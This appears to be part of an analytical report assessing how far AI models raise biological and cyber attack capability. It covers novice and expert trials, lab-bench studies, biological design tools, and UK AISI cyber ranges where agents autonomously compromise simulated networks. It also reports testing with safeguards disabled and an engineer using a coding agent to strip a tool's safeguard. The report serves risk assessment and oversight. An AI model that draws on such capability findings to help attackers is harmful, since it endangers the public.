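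Beam scored 61% on the pathogen test that Zhang and colleagues used, against an expert reference of 31%, and ranked first among 13 downloadable models. Yet nine out of ten novices who had access to Beam for five hours produced plans that scored zero. A model can contain expert knowledge that a novice doesn't know how to ask for or can't assemble into a plan.

### Can a generalist replace a specialist?

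Most of the trials above tested whether people do better with AI than without it. The exercises with Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 tested whether AI can make up for missing expertise. Each team paired a PhD-level biologist with an expert in using LLMs, and had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The task was defensive, but the exercises are relevant to misuse because a plot that needs a rare specialist is much harder to staff.

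With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools. Anthropic called the result its strongest single sign that the model might replace scarce expertise. But with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five if the ranking were random.

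In the second exercise, by contrast, specialists using Mythos 5.1 scored marginally higher than generalists, though Anthropic reports that graders couldn't reliably tell which kind of team had written each plan. The specialists also noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model hadn't flagged. Together, the two exercises suggest that the gap between generalists and specialists is small when both have a strong model, at least on paper. These results don't extend to novices, because every team included a trained biologist.

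Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* makes a stronger claim about Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 released to the public with safeguards. It says the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could provide "significant uplift" to a malicious actor. The exercises make such uplift plausible for someone with scientific training, but none of them measured whether a plan would work.

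### Refusals and graders' judgement

A low score with an ordinary LLM can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to share it. Anthropic and other companies avoid this ambiguity by testing a version without the usual safeguards. The Mythos Preview result therefore shows what a person could do after getting past the safeguards and probably overstates the help an ordinary user would get.

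Zhang and colleagues used unmodified commercial models, and 89.6% of the participants with LLMs gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. That figure comes from a flawed automated reading of participants' written comments, which also recorded LLM refusals for 22% of the internet-only group, who weren't supposed to have an LLM. Many of the questions also concerned legitimate laboratory work, which there is less reason to refuse than an open request for a weapon. Still, the result suggests that safeguards may not stop people from gathering useful knowledge in pieces.

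Refusals can distort comparisons in the other direction too. Novices beat the average model on Zhang's long virology exercise partly because two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the requests, and each refusal scored zero.

Written plans have no answer key, so the results depend on experts' opinions. Gupta and colleagues had at least four people grade each plan and added another when scores differed widely. Reflection AI had one expert grade plans with a fixed scoring guide. Three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Their scores differ so much that the average is hard to rely on.

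MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* argues that most of Anthropic's case that the model can't replace the rarest experts rests on human judgements, which may come from fewer than ten experts. The criticism is fair, and it applies to reassuring and alarming results alike. Reviewers of Mythos Preview agreed that it helped most where the user knew least, but one of the experts who tested it suggested that this may partly be because people can't spot errors outside their own field.

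More graders would reduce the noise in the scores but would not show whether a plan works. These trials all measure access to knowledge, including the ability to organise it, but not execution. Anthropic acknowledges that a significant gap would remain between writing even a perfectly scored protocol and carrying it out. The research group Active Site tested execution directly in a laboratory trial, which is the source of the uncertain 1.4-fold estimate used earlier for hands-on work.

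### Biological design tools and coding agents

Besides LLMs, this part of the informational channel includes biological design tools, which are AI systems that work with biological data instead of conversation. One kind predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, a string of letters standing for its chemical building blocks. Another generates candidate sequences from a description of what a protein should do or bind to. A third learns from DNA and can estimate the effect of a mutation or write new stretches of sequence. Medical researchers use such tools to develop drugs and vaccines.

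These tools are widely available. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. It examined 57 leading tools closely and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. But a user who downloads a tool typically still has to install software, prepare data, write code and know which of the many results are worth pursuing.

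Righetti, Lukosiute and Black discuss this barrier in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 article published by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Biosecurity specialists used to divide the risk in two. LLMs would "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge, and design tools would "raise the ceiling" by letting experts design something worse than existing threats. Coding agents weaken this division because they can run the design tools for their users. Less specialised people could then use the tools, and experts could test many more designs. Righetti and colleagues also expect agents to make it easier to build new tools and to strip safeguards from open ones.

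Righetti and colleagues' evidence is a small case study in which one of them, an AI engineer without a background in biology, used a coding agent to weaken a safeguard in an existing tool. The work took a weekend, while a specialist had earlier needed several weeks for a similar result. The comparison is loose because there was no control group, the engineer could use code that came out after the specialist's work, and the improvement on data the tool hadn't seen was not statistically significant. They judge the misuse risk from the altered tool to be low. Still, the case supports the modest claim that the need for programming skill is a weaker barrier than it was.

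A test in Anthropic's system cards supports the same conclusion. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied measurements for a small set of RNA sequences without revealing what they were. The task was to predict the measurements for other sequences and to propose new ones that would score higher. Dyno had already given it to 57 leading people in the field, who had two to three hours to complete it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 predicted better than 90% of them, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs. The model had minimal prompting, so someone with little training could presumably have started the same process.

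Better software may not be enough, because a design tool also needs data to learn from. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, a well-known tool for predicting protein shapes, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public database of protein structures used to train it cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. If a harmful application needs measurements that nobody has made, a coding agent can't produce them by writing code. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong constraint but are unsure how far this holds across problems in biology.

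A computer-generated design is still information until someone makes and tests it. How often designs work varies greatly with what they are for. Chan and colleagues report that one family of models designed antimicrobial peptides (short protein-like molecules), 97% of which showed activity in experiments. Predicting a structure, designing one working molecule and producing a viable organism are separate achievements, and success at the first is little evidence of success at the last. Researchers have used AI to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, but had to build and test them to find the 16 that were viable. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and experiments confirmed that it worked.

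## Trials at the laboratory bench, and automated laboratories

In the summer of 2025, Active Site gave 153 novices access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks to test whether LLMs would help them do hands-on biological work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. The trial is the main evidence that LLMs help novices much less at the bench than on written tasks.

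### How the Active Site trial worked

Participants had at most two weeks' experience of the main laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLM group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before being assigned to a group.

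Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a short statement of each goal, but no instructions. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The five tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically separate, so nobody could combine the products into something dangerous. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

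The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Pipetting was a warm-up and RNA measurement an extension. Active Site gives these success rates:

| Task | Internet and LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
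| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a risk ratio of 0.79. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with LLMs succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). Those with LLMs also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with LLMs and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison excludes people who dropped out, and it was one of several that Hong and colleagues made without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

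People with LLMs also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and a larger share of the LLM group completed every step except the last one in molecular cloning. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people progress. These gains could matter outside an eight-week trial, since someone who stalls at a late step might succeed given another month, but nobody has tested whether the gains lead to completed tasks.

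### What the estimate rules out

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They decided to do this after the trial, so the result is more tentative than the main comparison. They estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is only about a 2.5% probability that the true ratio is above that range, so a fourfold gain is very unlikely, but a doubling or a small loss is quite possible.

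In the earlier hypothetical chain, a novice had a 0.05 chance of completing the hands-on work. Applying the interval would change that chance to between 0.037 and 0.13, so at least 87 in 100 attempts would still fail at this stage.

The estimate describes an average novice, but the same few people tended to succeed at every task. In the internet-only group, 12% succeeded at virus production and 18% at molecular cloning. If these successes had been unrelated, about 2% of the group would have managed both, but 6.6% completed all three core tasks. Multiplying the average rates would therefore have underestimated the number of capable novices by a factor of three.

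The low completion rate also limits what the main comparison can show. Two more finishers in the LLM group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of people to finish without LLMs and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the completion rate they observed, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It would miss even a tripling of the odds, to about 17% completion, about a quarter of the time.

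Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of people to finish without LLMs and 27% with them. The trial clearly contradicts the 27% figure, but it doesn't rule out the predicted ratio of about 2.3, which lies within the pooled interval. The result was surprising mostly because novices found the work so hard, with or without LLMs.

### Why the gain was smaller than on computer tasks

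On computer tasks, Zhang and colleagues found a roughly fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer (a risk ratio of about 3.5). The age of the models can't explain the difference, because their participants used models of the same generation.

Baseline success rates are part of the explanation. When 55% of people succeed at cell culture with the internet alone, a group in which everyone succeeded would reach a risk ratio of only 1.8. Zhang's internet-only group answered about 5% of questions correctly, so a much larger ratio was possible. Baseline rates don't explain the weak results in molecular cloning, where fewer than one person in five succeeded.

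People also need a different kind of help at the bench than on a written test. A written test supplies the question, and a novice can copy it into an LLM. At the bench, the novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues point out that standard test questions use experts' vocabulary, which novices may lack. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. People who used the LLMs more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

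Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text does. Between the second and eighth weeks, LLM users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without LLMs became more convinced that the models would have helped.

The results by task don't fit very well with the idea that manual skill is the barrier. Cell culture depends on practised observation and manual skill, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it, and it was the task where LLMs seemed to help most. Molecular cloning involves a lot of computer work, which LLMs should be good at, but they gave no advantage there.

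Researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND went back to the participants' chat records and notebooks to find out why. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) explains that people had to choose the right materials and method for molecular cloning before starting at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 members of the LLM group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the bench work was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who began their last attempt with a workable plan. The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 in 29, or 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

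The bad plans were often due to wrong advice from the models. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the LLM group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. This estimate is optimistic, since people who could choose the right plan were probably also better at lab work. Still, it suggests that better advice could have had a noticeable effect even if participants' lab skills had stayed the same.

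The reanalysis also changes how the 1.42 estimate fits into a risk model. Participants had to find out what to do as well as do it, so the estimate already combines knowledge with manual work. The chain multiplies it by a separate gain in knowledge, which may count some of the same help twice.

SecureBio has taken a side in the wider dispute over tacit knowledge. Its researchers Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on laboratory inexperience for security. However, the count of workable plans doesn't depend on that view and can be checked against the notebooks.

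### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

Other hands-on studies have been small or short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a wet lab. Five used the OpenAI model o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet. All ten attempted a routine three-day exercise with bacteria.

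Three of the five people with o1 completed the exercise at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. A final chemical test found the intended product in samples from three of those four and two of those three. With groups this small, a first-attempt gap at least this large in favour of the o1 group would occur about one time in four even if o1 made no difference. Staff also gave hints to people who got stuck, which makes the second attempts especially hard to interpret.

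The observations are more useful than the scores. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could watch and talk through a camera and microphone. They found it distracting and mostly went back to text. It also told people to press red buttons on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. Bengio and colleagues expect live video help to convey some practical skill, but this early experience suggests that it can also confuse a beginner who has no way of knowing that an instruction is wrong. Romero-Severson and colleagues still think a laboratory assistant that can see and speak will probably be the most useful kind for unskilled people.

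### Newer models and more experienced people

The most obvious objection to both trials is that their models are out of date. Active Site's participants started with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back and handle badly written prompts much better. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably show a larger effect on molecular cloning, but how much larger is uncertain because no randomised bench trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

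Newer models still have trouble deciding what to do next in laboratory work, which matters to a novice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 tasks built from real records in drug discovery and genomics. An AI agent received everything the laboratory knew at some point in a project and had to choose the next step. Judged against what the scientists had decided, the best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They were good at interpreting past experiments, and a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice can't supply that hint. However, these were research decisions with no published answer, and someone repeating an established procedure faces fewer of them.

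Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to test. A trained biologist can ask a precise question and recognise a bad answer, so experts should benefit from a new model before novices do. If governments wait for a trial in which novices succeed, experts may already have had dangerous help for some time. The person identified as the culprit in the 2001 anthrax letters was an expert, and people with PhD-level training clearly benefited in Anthropic's written exercises.

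The main reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would attempt an attack, in a country with 300 million untrained people and 200,000 trained biologists. That gives 300 novices and 0.2 experts, so an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose equal risk. In the earlier example, where strong actors passed each step 90% of the time and weak ones 10%, the strong actors were about 59,000 times as likely to complete five steps but only 81 times as likely to complete two. The number of hard steps that remain therefore affects which group deserves more attention. The calculation also assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want to attack, and nobody knows whether they are.

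There is little bench evidence on experienced people. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of LLMs on cell culture, but nearly all their participants were near the bottom of the experience scale. Chan and colleagues describe a system, CRISPR-GPT, that helped junior researchers complete gene-editing experiments. This shows that people with some training can use such advice, but Chan and colleagues did not measure how the researchers would have done without it. Experts also vary much more than novices, so a trial would need either large groups or a design in which each scientist does comparable tasks with and without AI.

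One of the researchers who ran the Active Site trial drew five lessons from it in an article for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The most practical lesson is about timing. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models appeared while the trial was running. The article therefore proposes running bench trials about every six months, separately from releases, and using them to check whether quicker tests are still informative. This only works if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, and it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

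Funding the trial was a smaller obstacle than staffing it. The trial cost $1.9 million, between the costs of two well-known sets of biology test questions ($0.4 million and $2.9 million), but it took four people more than a year. Trials with experts would be even harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. Since safeguards also take months to build, the article recommends that companies start building them before a trial shows they are needed.

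The author also cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what would happen outside the laboratory. The conditions at Active Site could have biased the result either way. Participants couldn't ask another person for help or work on the tasks at home, and they were paid mostly by the hour, whereas a determined attacker might work for years and write to specialists under a pretext. But participants also had a stocked laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, avoid attention or join the separate tasks into one process. These conditions affected both groups, so they distort the absolute success rates more obviously than the comparison between the groups.

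### Who does the handling in an automated laboratory

A person with little bench skill could in principle still go from a design to a result by using a liquid-handling robot, a contract laboratory or a cloud laboratory. A liquid-handling robot moves measured amounts of liquid between containers. A contract laboratory has staff who carry out experiments for paying customers. A cloud laboratory lets customers send instructions over the internet to largely automated equipment.

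OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine molecular cloning procedure, scientists tried them and uploaded the results, and the model used these to suggest further changes. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. OpenAI confirmed this improvement in three independent experiments, but it is specific to this set-up, and the gains from several other promising changes shrank on retesting.

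The figure of 79 measures the yield of a procedure when trained people carry it out, so it can't be compared with the 1.42 from the novice trial. A higher yield gives a skilled worker more product or more tolerance for small losses, but it doesn't help someone who has chosen the wrong materials.

In the same project, Red Queen Bio and the company Robot on Rails built a robot that converts plain English instructions into movements, and tested it on an early version of the improved procedure. The robot achieved a 2.13-fold gain over the standard method, compared with 2.39-fold for people, so it could be used to identify the better procedure. But its absolute yield was about a tenth of what people obtained. OpenAI suggests that the robot may not reproduce subtle features of manual handling, so it also seems to lack some tacit knowledge.

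Other systems have gone further with particular tasks. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory tests in which o4-mini-high, a 2025 OpenAI model, wrote scripts that successfully directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA. BioMARS used AI agents and a two-armed robot to culture cells, with results comparable to manual work. Two earlier systems, Coscientist and ChemCrow, used GPT-4 to plan and run chemical reactions on automated equipment. Misuse of an AI that directly controls such equipment would belong to the physical channel.

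Specialists chose these tasks and set up the equipment, so the demonstrations don't show that a novice could do the same. Automating one step also leaves the others to be done. Cell culture, which BioMARS handled well, was the core task that Active Site's novices found easiest. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a broader test by Sequitur Research of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can complete on its own. The test simulated a workflow with harmless organisms, so even a perfect score wouldn't account for spills, contamination or badly calibrated machines.

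Legitimate scientists face the same limits. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, September 2026) describes a survey in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT asked 637 scientists about their use of AI. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested ideas. The respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be prohibitively expensive.

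*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics. A computer can check a proposed mathematical answer at almost no cost, while a biological test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Zitnik calls the evidence for a complete cycle, in which AI proposes an experiment, gets the result and revises its idea, "still often anecdotal". A robot that works overnight shortens the cycle, but living material still takes time to grow.

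Hiring a laboratory also brings in other people who may notice what the customer is doing. A provider can verify a customer's identity, ask what the work is for, refuse certain materials and have staff review a request before anything runs. There is little public evidence on how consistently contract and cloud laboratories do this. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can also check orders against known hazardous sequences. Chan and colleagues regard synthesis as a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule, but they warn that AI-assisted design is straining existing screening methods.

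In the chain model, such checks can cancel the advantage a cloud laboratory gives a novice. Suppose the laboratory raised the novice's chance of completing the hands-on work from 0.05 to 0.5, but providers refused nine harmful requests in ten. The chance would fall back to 0.05, and the refused customers would have drawn attention to themselves. Someone who used their own robot would avoid that review, but they would have to buy and maintain the machine, obtain the materials and, for now, have enough skill to notice when it had failed.

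## Simulated cyberattacks, including on industrial controls

Cyberattacks are easier to test from start to finish than biological attacks. Active Site had to keep its laboratory tasks separate for safety, but researchers can let an AI agent attack a whole simulated network, called a cyber range, and see how far it gets.

### What a range measures

Question-and-answer tests check what a model knows by comparing its answers with a key. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, went straight to "capture the flag" puzzles when many testers still relied on graded questions, according to a talk on its methods, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. In these puzzles, a model has to use its knowledge to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports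 that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks of this kind. No model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025.

Each puzzle tests one skill in isolation. A range links many steps across a network, and the agent has to plan, keep track of what it has found and recover from its mistakes. High scores on single tasks don't guarantee success on a range, just as a mostly correct virology protocol can still fail. A model with one try at each of 32 independent steps, and a 90% chance of passing each, would complete all 32 about 3% of the time (0.9^32). Real agents can usually retry a failed step, so a range also tests whether they notice when a step has failed.

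Cyber ranges measure what an AI agent can do alone, usually compared with the time a human expert would need for the same attack. They have no comparison group of people working without AI, so they give no uplift or risk ratio, and their results aren't directly comparable with those of the biology trials.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

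AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, none of which finished either range. The first complete runs came in April, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported more in May.

| Models | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Cooling Tower (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models released up to February 2026 | Best run: 22 steps | Most recent models: 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, 3 at most |
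| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Not finished |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | No result given |

The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is fairly weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much nearly one time in five. The change on Cooling Tower is more informative, since no model had finished it before. Both results came from a newer version of a model that AISI had already tested, so a government that tests only at each new release could miss such changes.

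Cooling Tower has far fewer steps than The Last Ones, but models took longer to finish it. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and one hard step can stop an agent, as in the chain models of biological attacks. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary IT sections, the office-style computing around the industrial equipment, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking operational technology. The newer version got through both the IT and industrial parts in three attempts.

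The results also depend on how much computing the tester pays for. Testers limit each run by tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the comparison of seven models, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the agent. Performance was still rising at the upper limit, so a model that fails at 100 million tokens might succeed for an attacker who pays for more.

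### How fast the ability is growing

AISI couldn't estimate a trend from only two ranges, so it used its larger set of single-skill tasks. It estimated how long a human expert would take on each task, and timed real experts on more than a third of them. It then calculated the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes.

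In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, the time horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

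The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar growth rate from Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm. Lyptus tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found that the length of tasks they can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. That estimate uses a 50% success rate, so the task lengths aren't comparable with AISI's, though the growth rates roughly are.

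None of these figures is a good guide to the speed of progress at the end of 2026, because models can already complete the hardest tasks in AISI's set. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

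### Can AI carry out a long attack without people?

The *International AI Safety Report* stated in February 2026 that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks without people. The evidence at the time supported this. The best run on The Last Ones had stopped at step 22. AISI's paper equated that to about six hours of an expert's work, out of the 14 it then estimated for the whole attack.

Whether the April result contradicted them depends on what "reliably" means. A model that finishes three attempts in ten fails most of the time, but an attacker who can try five times, with the same chance each time, has an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^5). This calculation suits a range, which testers can reset after every attempt. In a real company, a failed attempt might alert the staff and make the next one harder. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended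 networks once someone had gained access. It was still reasonable to think that AI acting alone could not successfully attack a well-defended network.

That position became much harder to defend on December 1, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a tougher range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no weaknesses planted for an attacker to find.

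*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 74%, which most people would still call reliable. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

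The models had a goal but no suggested route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its previous ranges, and it weakens the objection that an agent can only repeat known attacks on known flaws.

A configuration error made the range easier than AISI intended. The models skipped part of the planned attack because they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, and nobody knows how often they would have succeeded without the error. AISI had also turned off a standard Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. The models only had to gain administrative control of one part of the network, and didn't have to steal data unnoticed or keep their access for months.

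Even with these reservations, the February statement is out of date. AI can now carry out a long attack on a small, fairly well-secured network without human help, and can do so repeatedly. It is still unclear whether it can do the same while skilled people are watching the network and responding.

### What an attacker could use

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, much as Anthropic did in its biology trials, so an ordinary customer would probably get less help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A long attack takes many requests, and a refusal at a critical step could end it. OpenAI also monitors accounts that it considers high-risk. But a refusal rate for separate requests doesn't measure how often a determined person would complete a whole attack,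 and AISI's test wasn't designed to measure that either.

Safeguards matter less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best of them were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. They were also cheaper to run. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

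If that lag had stayed the same, downloadable models would have matched Mythos Preview's April performance some time between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because the lag came from a period before the large jump with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It also considered evidence from ranges weaker than evidence from single tasks, since it had few ranges and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

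### Why no robot is needed

An intruder who takes control of a plant's own equipment can use it to cause physical harm, as in the earlier example of the hacked water utility. This is the main reason tests of hacking ability are relevant to physical harm, and why counting only AI-guided drones and robots would miss part of that harm.

Evidence on industrial equipment is more limited than on company networks, but it also suggests that AI can help attackers. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a September report that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against a type of industrial controller that water utilities use.

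In October, the cybersecurity company Frenos published a larger test of planning. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%, less than the best foreign open-weight model, at 36.2%. Frenos didn't name the models, so the ranking is hard to explain. The lower-scoring frontier models may have refused more often or been worse at the task. As with the written biology plans, a good score doesn't mean the plan would work. Frenos also gave the models information that a real attacker would have to gather.

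The consulting firm Booz Allen went beyond planning and tested AI agents in its isolated laboratory, where they met every objective in eight scenarios (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, the agents reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. This is the most direct evidence that an agent can move physical equipment by itself. However, Booz Allen and Frenos both sell security services, so they benefit commercially from alarming results, and moving a machine in a laboratory falls far short of causing a disaster at a working plant.

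### Defenders and the value of speed

The ranges' largest omission is people defending against the attack. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders, and an agent isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its computers, but it has no security team, and no human or AI responds to an intrusion.

How much a security team would help depends partly on how long the attack takes. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance (an invented figure) of noticing an intruder and shutting it out each hour. An attack that lasts 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would then finish before they stopped it about 11% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the figure rises to about 45%, and an attack as short as Booz Allen's 16 minutes would nearly always finish first. A faster model therefore has an advantage over human defenders even if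 it is no more skilful. This calculation assumes that working faster doesn't make an intruder easier to notice, which may well be wrong, since a burst of unusual activity can trigger an alarm.

Real networks also differ from ranges in ways that favour the attacker. Zero Energy is small, with no real users to make mistakes and no old, forgotten systems. It also lacks the cloud services most companies rely on, so it is hard to say whether a typical company would be easier or harder to attack. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article from June 2026 on using AI for cyber defence, cautions that tests in synthetic environments give only "a limited understanding of real-world use".

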